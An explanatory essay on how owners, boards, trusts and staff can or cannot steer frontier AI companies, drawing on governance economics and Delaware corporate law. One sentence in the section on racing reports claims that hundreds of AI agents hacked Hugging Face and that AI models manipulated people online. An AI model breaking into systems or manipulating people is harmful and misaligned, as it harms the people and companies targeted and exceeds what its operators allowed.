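# Can mission-driven owners or board members steer a frontier AI company?

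## Who decides what an AI company does?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Most of their funding comes from investors who expect a return. A smaller group of investors, donors, trustees and directors got involved because they think the technology could do great harm and want a say in how the companies handle it. Some own shares, some sit on boards, and some run foundations or trusts with special rights over a company.

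Whether mission-driven owners or board members can steer a frontier AI company depends on both who has the legal right to make its decisions and who makes them in practice.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can fire them. The chief executive and other managers run the business, which at an AI company includes deciding what to train, how to test it and when to release it.

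Shareholders decide very little directly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists the exceptions: changes to the corporate charter, mergers, rulings on which directors have conflicts of interest, and the election of directors. Elections matter most because the board controls nearly everything else. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes the election rules at the parent company of Google and DeepMind. All ten directors stand every year, each needs a majority of the votes present at the meeting, and shareholders can remove a director with or without cause. The board expects a sitting director who loses to offer a resignation, but may refuse it.

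In a young private company, board seats go to whoever supplies the money. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually ask for board seats to reduce their risk, and take preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. As a group, they often end up with most of the votes. Control of the board lets them hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and pay, and influence whether to sell the company. If the business runs into trouble, new investors may insist on a new board of their own as a condition of rescuing it.

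Ordinary release decisions are made well below this level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, has an internal Safety Advisory Group assess each model and recommend safeguards. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release, but it has to choose to intervene. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes these decisions. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that they go to the board.

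### Votes and profits can come apart

A share usually carries cash-flow rights (a claim on the company's profits) and voting rights (a say in electing directors and approving major changes). In the simplest kind of company, someone who owns a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes, but most of the leading AI developers are not set up this way.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that Mark Zuckerberg controls about 13.5% of the company's shares but 60.8% of its votes, because almost all of those shares carry ten votes each. Some of the shares belong to a Chan Zuckerberg research organisation, and Zuckerberg votes them without having any financial interest in them. Anthropic has separated voting power from financial interest more fully. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the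 shares that give its founders and its trust their power carry no economic rights, while another class, held mainly by business partners, has a full claim on profits and almost no votes.

The size of an investment is a poor guide to the power that comes with it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the business and appoints all of its directors, while another investor could own a larger share and appoint none.

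SpaceX counts as an AI developer because it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes that May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the share terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the class of shares that Musk dominates elects a majority of the board. SpaceX also warned investors that Musk can control the "election of all our directors", according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026).

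Unlike the other companies, Microsoft is owned almost entirely by investors unaffiliated with it, whose stock was worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025 (Microsoft, *Form 10-K*, 2026). In its most recent completed election, each of its twelve directors needed only a majority of the votes cast to win a seat (Microsoft, 2025).

In late 2026 control of the six companies stood as follows, with vote shares from their latest available filings.

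| Company | Controlling votes | Who picks the board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints and can remove every director | Stokel-Walker |
| Anthropic | Founders' company, 50.1% of general votes | A trust picks four of seven; founders control the vote on three | Anthropic; Stokel-Walker |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% | Shareholders, yearly; Page and Brin together hold a majority | Alphabet |
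| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Shareholders, yearly; Zuckerberg alone holds a majority | Meta |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, 85.1% before its share offering | Musk, through two separate votes | Axios; SpaceX |
| Microsoft | No controlling holder | Shareholders, at the annual meeting | Microsoft |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission guardian, which here means a person or body that investors don't choose and that can put the company's purpose ahead of investors' profit. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, one or two founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, so a safety-minded shareholder who disagrees with them can do little more than argue. At Microsoft, such a shareholder would have to persuade the holders of a majority of the votes cast.

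### Formal and real authority

Votes or board seats give a person formal authority, the legal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, and they trace the difference to information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less than the subordinate and has broadly similar aims will usually do better by approving whatever the subordinate proposes.

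Their model has a principal (here, the board) and an agent (here, management) choosing among several projects. Neither knows at the start how the projects would turn out. The board can put in time and learn this with probability *E*, and management learns it with probability *e*. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best, worth *B* to it. If only management is informed, management proposes its own favourite and the board approves. That project is worth only *αB* to the board on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the two sides' interests agree. The board's expected payoff is

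*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost to the board of informing itself, which climbs steeply as *E* approaches 1. The middle term covers the cases in which management has real authority. They occur with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*.

Take a model release. Management wants to launch on Thursday. If the directors understood the test results as well as the engineers do, they would ask for another month of work on one dangerous capability. They have a summary, two days and other jobs. Suppose directors in this position manage to get to the bottom of one release in ten, while management understands nineteen in twenty. Management then effectively decides 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of releases, although the board could lawfully have stopped every one of them. (The figures are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would reverse the result.)

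Real authority moves further down the hierarchy when superiors are too overloaded to learn much about each decision, or when a decision is so urgent that they have no time to examine it. It also moves down when the right to intervene is split among several superiors or requires their unanimous agreement. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Directors who first see a safety report in launch week presumably have to rubber-stamp that too.

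A subordinate may tell a powerful superior less when the two want different enough things, for fear that the superior will use the information to overrule the subordinate's proposal. This is a problem for anyone hoping to fix an AI company by appointing safety-minded directors. As their outlook diverges from management's, they need its information more, but management has less reason to volunteer it.

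In one respect, the model fits ordinary business better than AI safety. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that management's favourite project is at least somewhat good for the board, so approving it without knowing the details is better than doing nothing. A director who thinks a release might be catastrophic need not accept that assumption, and could sensibly refuse just because they don't know enough. Aghion and Tirole say the assumption is easy to relax, but refusing may be hard in a real boardroom, where the director has to delay a product without being able to say what is wrong with it, against people who know it far better.

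Employees can also leave. Subordinates have no reason to quit in Aghion and Tirole's basic model, though the two note that quitting becomes relevant once a superior's choice can seriously hurt a subordinate. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in November 2023, when they used their undoubted right to dismiss Altman. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

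### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) exists partly to free directors from a duty to shareholders that they might otherwise have. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, he says, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company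 was worth. Directors of a PBC could have taken such concerns into account.

The *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of Delaware's corporation law (sections 361 to 368) contains the rules. Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. It does not rank or weight them. A director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is very easy to meet. A board could probably meet it either by releasing a powerful model because the revenue pays for safety research or by withholding the same model because of the risk.

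Other provisions give directors even more freedom. They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance between profit and purpose. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike that balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because Delaware companies can shield directors from paying damages for most failings short of disloyalty or bad faith.

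Under section 366, the company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. The company has to publish the report, use an outside standard, or get outside certification only if its charter or bylaws require it.

Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares can sue over the balancing duty. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock in an unlisted company worth $500 billion, but only $2 million if it were listed. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made such a suit possible for many more people. Customers, neighbours and members of the public who own no shares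 still cannot bring one, even if a model has harmed them.

A suit might not push towards safety either, because a shareholder can just as well complain that the board gave too little weight to profit. The court would apply the same forgiving standard in both cases. PBC status gives legal cover to a board that already wants to put safety first, but it does very little to constrain a board that doesn't.

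### How to tell whether anyone had influence

Suppose a respected safety researcher joins an AI company's board, and six months later the company delays a model. The researcher may have caused the delay, or the model may have been late anyway. Even if it was late anyway, the company can cite the delay and the researcher's board seat as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

From here on, a person or body has influence if a decision came out differently than it would have without them. Influence is distinct from legitimacy, which is the trust a company gains with staff, customers, officials and the public because respected people are attached to it. An appointment can bring a lot of legitimacy and no influence, and the two can look the same to outsiders for years.

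Good evidence of influence would be a release that the company delayed after a named director objected, a policy that management rewrote because a trustee rejected the first version, or an executive whom the board removed and who was not reinstated. Judging each case also requires some idea of what management had planned to do before the intervention.

Outsiders seldom see how boards make decisions. Boards meet in private, and companies, as the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, are "not required to make very much public". The fight over the OpenAI dismissal was exceptional because it took place in public, but the motive is still disputed. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the industry's most visible use of board power may be weak evidence of whether directors can win an argument over safety.

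A board can also change what a company does without casting a vote, because managers who expect it to refuse a risky launch may never propose one. A safety committee that never halts a release might be having this effect or none, and its voting record would be the same either way. A decision to give up revenue or let a rival take the lead would help to distinguish the two cases. A small concession is weak evidence, because management might well have made it anyway. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

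## Does safety-motivated money change a company on its own?

Suppose an investor who worries about AI risk puts $100 million into a frontier AI company and gets shares but no board seat or veto. Without this investor, another fund would have bought the same shares at the same price, and the company would have had the same money, managers and plans. The investment has therefore changed only who owns the shares.

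The displacement problem is that an investor adds only the money a company could not have raised elsewhere. If other investors would have supplied $95 million of a $100 million investment, the safety-motivated investor has added $5 million, and that only pays for more of what the company was already doing. To change how the company behaves, the investor has to affect the company's cost of capital or attach conditions to the money.

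### Buying and selling shares barely moves the cost of capital

When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price falls until others will buy them. The company must then sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises. Its cost of capital (the return it must offer investors) rises, so some projects stop being worthwhile. Investors who favour a careful company should lower its cost of capital in the same way.

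The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, work out how large this effect is. They compare a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some of them refuse to own "dirty" companies, meaning those that impose costs on society. The refusal widens the gap in the cost of capital between dirty and clean companies by approximately

*MRP* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

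*MRP* is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. *V* is the dirty companies' share of the stock market, *γ* is the fraction of wealth held by investors who shun them, and *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares. When *ρ* is close to 1, the two are near substitutes, so other investors need little extra return to hold more dirty shares.

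For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen use a risk premium of 6%, a dirty share of 27%, a correlation of 0.93 and a *γ* of 2%, the fraction of mutual fund money in socially screened funds. This gives an effect of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, so a company raising $10 billion would pay an extra $440,000 a year. Even with the highest estimate of *γ* they found, 33%, the effect is only about 11 basis points. By the same formula, the owners of about 82% of all wealth would have to refuse for the gap to widen by one percentage point.

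Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies that joined or left a socially screened share index. Joining raised the share price by about 0.24%, which they could not distinguish statistically from no effect. They conclude that socially conscious investors should buy shares and use their rights of control.

### Exit against voice

Economists call selling out or boycotting "exit", and voting or pressing management "voice". Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare the two in a model where each company does harm *h* unless it pays a cost *d* to clean up. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight *λ* between 0 (purely selfish) and 1. An investor who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes for the clean-up if

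*λ* × [*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*] > *s* × *d*

The right-hand side is the investor's own loss. The left-hand side is the net benefit to everyone else, weighted by how much the investor cares about them. An investor with a tiny stake loses almost nothing, so even slight concern for others is enough to make them vote for cleaning up. If most shareholders have that concern and the vote is binding, the company cleans up whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost.

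Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The pollution caused an estimated $350 million in harm. Incineration would have cost an owner of 20% of DuPont $3.8 million, and that owner would have opposed it if they valued other people's welfare at less than about a hundredth of their own. Someone with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents.

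This is awkward for an investor who puts most of their fortune into one AI company to make it safer. The bigger their stake, the more a delayed product costs them. Someone who owns an index fund loses less by voting on principle, but has very few votes, and those count for little where founders hold a majority. Broccardo and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how large the harm is, but at an AI company that is usually what people disagree about.

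Selling shares (exit) works less well than voting them (voice) in their model, because selfish investors buy much of what the concerned ones sell. Nobody divests and no company changes unless the most socially responsible investors would be willing to bear most of the clean-up cost. Exit beats voice only when most shareholders are purely selfish, since a vote then achieves nothing. Exit can also do damage by pushing companies into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

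### When an investor does change what a company makes

Oehmke and Opp (2024) argue in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* that concerned investors can have an effect even when ordinary capital is plentiful. In their model, a founder needs outside money and can use either a dirty production method or a cleaner, more expensive one. Profit-seeking investors will finance either. A socially responsible fund then makes the founder an offer.

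If a fund only wants its own portfolio to look clean, it buys into companies that would have been clean anyway, and the dirty ones get their money from somebody else. To have an effect, the fund must care about the harm that would occur if it did *not* invest. It must also be willing to lose money, because a founder who switches to the cleaner method gives up profit and somebody has to make up the difference. Oehmke and Opp infer that a fund with impact should earn less than the market, and that one that matches or beats the market probably has none.

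The fund also needs a way to hold the founder to the agreement. Oehmke and Opp suggest a bond with a covenant (a binding condition) that specifies the production method, or voting shares that let the fund control the choice of method. A covenant at an AI company might require it to get outside testing before each release, or to reserve some computing power for safety research. It would be hard to write one that covered dangers nobody had thought of. Where a workable covenant is impossible, Oehmke and Opp favour voting shares.

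They also derive a way of ranking companies by how much good a fund's money would do, the social profitability index (SPI). If the founder cares only about profit and the fund counts all of the harm, it is

*SPI* = (Δ*φ* − Δ*π*) / (Δ*π* + *c*·*m*)

Here Δ*φ* is the harm avoided per unit of output and Δ*π* is the profit given up. The fund requires a fraction *c* of the claim on profits, and *m* depends on how much outside finance the company needs and can support. Suppose the cleaner method avoids $60 of harm and costs $10 of profit, *c* is a fifth, and *m* is $50. The index is then (60 − 10)/(10 + 10), or 2.5. It rises with the harm avoided, so the best investment may be a company that will still do a lot of harm afterwards.

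The index also rises with the founder's own concern for society, since a sympathetic founder needs less compensation. But it falls to zero once the founder cares enough to choose the cleaner method unaided. A safety-minded investor will probably find it easiest to agree with founders who already think the same way, and in this model funding those founders is the worst use of the money. Such an investment could still be justified if a careful company does outsiders some good, for instance by publishing safety research that its rivals use, which the basic model leaves out.

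In the model, the fund makes its sacrifice when the company sells new securities. Someone who buys Anthropic shares from another shareholder on the stock exchange gives Anthropic no money, so they have nothing to bargain with.

### The same $124 million in 2021 and in 2026

Anthropic's 2021 Series A, an early round of venture funding, raised $124 million. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to the writer Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The Series A was about 0.09% of the total raised. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic would bring in the same amount in about 16 hours.

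A company will concede no more to an investor than it would lose by doing without them. In an invented example, if the Series A investors had walked away in 2021, replacing them would have taken six months and required the founders to give up another 5% of the company. To avoid that, the founders might well have agreed to outside testing or a veto over some decisions. If an investor withdrew $124 million in late 2026 and the replacement money came on terms 1% worse, the loss would be $1.24 million.

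Even if an investor gave Anthropic $124 million as a gift, the money would pay for very little restraint. The company's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If a delayed model accounted for a tenth of that, one week's delay would cost roughly $130 million.

The prospectus also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz attributes the loss to an accounting effect, in which the rising value of Anthropic's stock forced the company to revalue notes that were already convertible into shares. The business itself produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. Anthropic will still need more money because it has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, but the amounts are so large that any one safety-minded investor is easy to replace.

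The cost-of-capital research probably understates the power of early investors, because it covers large listed companies. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review which found that exit has little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but can affect valuations in other kinds of investment, plausibly including a young company with few bidders. Still, early investors have to use that power before handing over the money, and Anthropic's first backers may not have obtained all they could have demanded.

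### What a respected name is worth

A backer who is trusted on safety also brings legitimacy, which later investors can't easily replace, even with billions of dollars. That legitimacy can save a company money on recruitment. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), the management researcher Vanessa Burbano hired people for short jobs on online marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers were willing to accept lower pay. Small online jobs are very different from AI research, but if a thousand researchers earning $1 million each accepted 5% less to work somewhere they believed was responsible, their employer would save $50 million a year.

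Some AI researchers choose an employer for its reputation for safety. According to the blogger Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, this was the main reason Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic. Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore helped it recruit someone to make its models more capable.

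Goodwill from officials could be even more valuable. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of one of its own models because of officials' findings. Trust might shorten such an interruption, though Anthropic's reputation evidently did not prevent one. The evidence on customers is weaker. A business that buys AI services may take respected backers as a sign that the supplier is reliable, but it also cares about price and quality.

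People who lend a company their names may get no influence in return. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a New York Magazine feature, reports that Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morality of its models but would not explain how their views affected its decisions. One of them wondered whether the company was using them for religious credibility. An investor named in a funding announcement could reasonably have a similar concern about being used for credibility.

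A backer can, however, withdraw legitimacy, and by late 2026 this may have given backers more leverage than money did. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 115 million views. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, although they note that company chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. The models of exit omit this effect because in them a departure matters only by changing the company's market value. A backer can carry out the threat only once, and it works only if the public is paying attention.

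### Do careful backers speed up the race?

Critics say that safety-minded investors make the danger worse. Their money and reputation help a new company build models as strong as its rivals', which pushes the rivals to speed up and then forces the new company to do the same. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it won't slow down on its own.

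Oehmke and Opp's model cannot settle this, because it assumes that more clean production is good for society. The critics argue that a larger "clean" AI company is still dangerous.

Investors often reply that someone less careful would have supplied the money anyway. If so, they haven't sped up the race, but they haven't made the company safer either. Let *a* be the fraction of an investment *x* that the company could not have raised elsewhere, and let *g* and *b* be the good and the harm done by each extra dollar of the company's growth. The investor's effect is

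*a* × *x* × (*g* − *b*)

When *a* is zero, so is everything else. An investor who wants credit for safety has to say that *a* is above zero, and must then show that the company's growth does more good than harm. (A shareholder with no influence could also get rich and give the money to safety research elsewhere. That might do a lot of good, but it wouldn't steer the company.)

The reply is stronger if it is about displacing careless companies instead of careless investors. If Anthropic takes customers and staff from a more reckless developer, its growth could reduce the overall risk. The evidence for this is mixed. Benton reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but Benton attributes that partly to luck.

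### Should safety-minded staff leave?

The same argument applies to employees, who supply labour instead of money. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) writes that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. Their chief executives warn of catastrophe but don't behave as if they had a choice. Bengio rejects each company's claim that it must build the technology first because only it would use it morally.

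Bengio also offers people who leave an alternative. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He says openly that LawZero needs people, so his appeal is partly a recruitment pitch, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

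The obvious answer to Bengio is that someone else will fill the job. Broccardo and colleagues treat a boycott by workers much like a boycott by consumers, in which people who care less make up part of the gap. A company with $131 billion can certainly afford to hire replacements. But researchers are less interchangeable than dollars, and the effect of losing one depends heavily on the job. If Coxon's replacement is equally skilled, the models will be much the same. In other jobs, the employee's judgment shapes the product. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move to the company to help design the character of its model Claude. A less thoughtful person in that job might produce a worse Claude.

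Worried employees who stay can also speak up as insiders. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter would have had fewer signatures if the most worried staff had already left. The endorsements required little of the companies, though, since the letter asked governments to develop tools and did not ask either company to stop anything.

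Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One of them, the alignment lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but added that Anthropic was trying its best.

Bengio's best evidence against staying is Coxon's account, quoted from Time, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Each of them may be right that one resignation would change little. A few hundred resignations at once would be much harder for a company to absorb, and threatening them can be enough, as it was when OpenAI's staff won Altman's return in 2023. Those staff were not asking for more caution, however, and nobody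 has yet organised a walkout on that scale for the sake of safety.

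## What can one or two dissenting directors achieve?

An investor with enough bargaining power can ask for a board seat as well as shares. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, held a seat on OpenAI's board. Such a person is usually a minority director, representing a group that can't outvote the rest of the board. Minority directors learn things that shareholders never hear and can argue with management before it acts, but they can lose every vote.

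### What comes with the seat

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, a board normally decides by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, and each director has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. A lone dissenter can put an objection in the minutes but cannot stop the decision. A board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so a dissenter can at least make the board meet and hear the objection before it acts.

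Directors may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. At an AI company, this should cover safety tests, incident reports and plans for the next model, which a shareholder would struggle to get. The right is most useful to a director who already knows which documents to ask for. It is weakest during an open dispute with the rest of the board, when a director most needs it, because the board can usually withhold the legal advice it gets about the dispute.

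A director owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, including those who want faster releases. The fund that arranged the appointment cannot tell the director how to vote. At a public benefit corporation, safety is a legitimate reason to oppose a profitable launch, but the director must still weigh it against profit and decide independently. Board business is also confidential, so a director who loses an argument about a dangerous model can't go to the press, and can discuss it with the fund only if the company has agreed to this.

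The other directors can also bypass a dissenter. Delaware law allows a board to delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, and the majority chooses who sits on it. Four directors out of seven could give authority over model releases to a committee that excludes the dissenter. They could also settle the question privately before the formal meeting that the law requires, and keep that meeting short.

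### Vetoes by contract

A reserved matter is a decision that the company cannot take without the consent of a named shareholder or director, who can therefore block it without support from other directors. A safety-minded investor might ask for a veto over the sale of the company, a change to its stated purpose, or the release of any model that outside testers have not examined.

Companies have long written vetoes into their charters, often for preferred shareholders. Many have also granted them in private contracts with shareholders, which are easier to arrange. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cast doubt on these contracts in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. The bank had signed one with Ken Moelis, its founder and controlling stockholder (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The board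 needed his consent before taking various actions (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026, *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into Dexit Debate*). The court struck down much of the agreement because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company.

Later that year, the state legislature passed Senate Bill 313, which added section 122(18). The section confirms that a board can give shareholders rights of this kind by contract, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains. A company can now promise current or future shareholders not to do certain things, or to do them only if a named person or body agrees. That person or body need not own shares, so an investor could in principle negotiate a veto and give it to an independent safety body. The contract cannot override the charter, and directors keep their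 usual duties when they sign it.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because it considered the pension fund's 2023 challenge to the 2014 agreement too late. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court therefore did not decide whether the vetoes were valid or address the substance of section 122(18). An investor who negotiates a contractual veto is relying on that statute. The ruling gives little guidance on how the state's highest court would read it, so putting the veto in the charter is safer, though slower.

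A shareholder with a contractual veto also has more freedom than a director. Shareholders who don't control a company can generally use their rights as they please, so a fund could block a release simply because it thinks the model is dangerous. But a veto cannot make a company hire more safety researchers or run a test that management would rather skip, and it covers only the decisions that the parties thought to list in advance.

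### The odds of casting the deciding vote

When a seven-seat board votes on a launch that one safety-minded director opposes, that director's vote changes the result only if the other six split three to three. Six people can vote yes or no in 64 ways, 20 of which are even splits. If the six vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the lone director's vote is decisive with probability 20/64, or about 31%.

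This assumption is generous, since directors who voted at random on product launches would soon be replaced. If each of the six instead has a 90% chance of backing management, the probability of an even split is 20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1.5%. With one such vote a month, the dissenter would change a result about once every six years. If four of the others always vote together, the dissenter never changes the result.

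The same method gives the odds for several safety-minded directors who vote together.

| Safety-minded directors | Others vote at even odds | Others each 90% likely to back management | Four others vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two | 63% | 8% | 0% |
| Three | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Four | 100% | 100% | Impossible |

A single director with a veto can always block the launch if launches are on the list of reserved matters. Without a veto, a second and third ally help a great deal when colleagues are undecided, but not when a majority has made up its mind. A fourth ally gives the dissenters a majority, though OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 that winning the vote may not be enough.

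The arithmetic leaves out persuasion, which can turn one vote into four. It also leaves out every decision that never comes to a vote.

### Most proposals arrive finished

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on complete, uncensored board minutes, which researchers almost never see. The minutes cover a year at each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, for a total of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. On average, 61% of the issues brought to the boards were updates that required no decision. When a decision was required, management offered more than one option only 1% of the time. The boards rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or partly, in 2.5% of cases, and in 1% of cases involving business matters.

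One of these companies had to replace a major strategic partner. Its chief executive kept the board informed about talks with possible replacements, chose one, and announced the choice as an update. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. A frontier AI company could easily handle a big training run this way, with directors approving a contract for computing power after management has decided how to use it.

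Two boards in the sample thought their company's annual budget was far too large. One made the chief executive draw up a smaller budget. The other approved the budget after the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence.

The boards also asked for further information on 8% of issues and took the initiative on about 8%. At 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Four companies replaced their chief executive or began to do so during the year, and in at least two cases the board had forced the chief executive out, though the departure could have looked voluntary.

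A safety-minded director will therefore probably achieve more by asking for a test result early, or proposing a safeguard before the plan is settled, than by voting against a finished product. The Israeli directors may have had an easier time than directors at AI companies, because chief executives at the Israeli companies attended board meetings but could not sit on the board. However, the minutes leave out private conversations among directors and executives, where some of the bargaining must have happened.

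### What worker directors won

Several European countries reserve board seats for employees' representatives, who are nearly always in the minority. They make a useful comparison because employees want higher pay, an aim that shareholders don't share and that is much easier to measure than safety.

Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. A reform then dropped the rule for new corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. The cutoff came from a last-minute compromise, so founders had little chance to time their incorporation around it.

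Workers gained very little from the seats. Jäger and colleagues put the effect on a company's pay premium (how much more it pays than others would for similar workers) at between 0.4% and 2.3%. They could not distinguish this from zero, and their main comparison rules out anything above 4%. Workers did not get a larger share of the company's income either. Their directors also did not do the damage that some economists had predicted. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital per worker.

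Jäger and colleagues offer an explanation based on Aghion and Tirole's theory of real authority. Owners always keep a majority in the German system, so they will let a minority have its way only on matters they consider unimportant, which do not include wages. If this is right, a safety-minded director could get a better incident report or an extra audit and still lose every argument about when to release the flagship model.

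The German directors were also limited because supervisory boards don't set wages directly. Norway is a closer match to the United States because its worker directors sit on a single board that also hires the chief executive. Employees there can demand a seat once their company has 30 employees. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) compares companies just below and just above that size. The share of companies with a worker director jumped at 30 employees, but wages did not.

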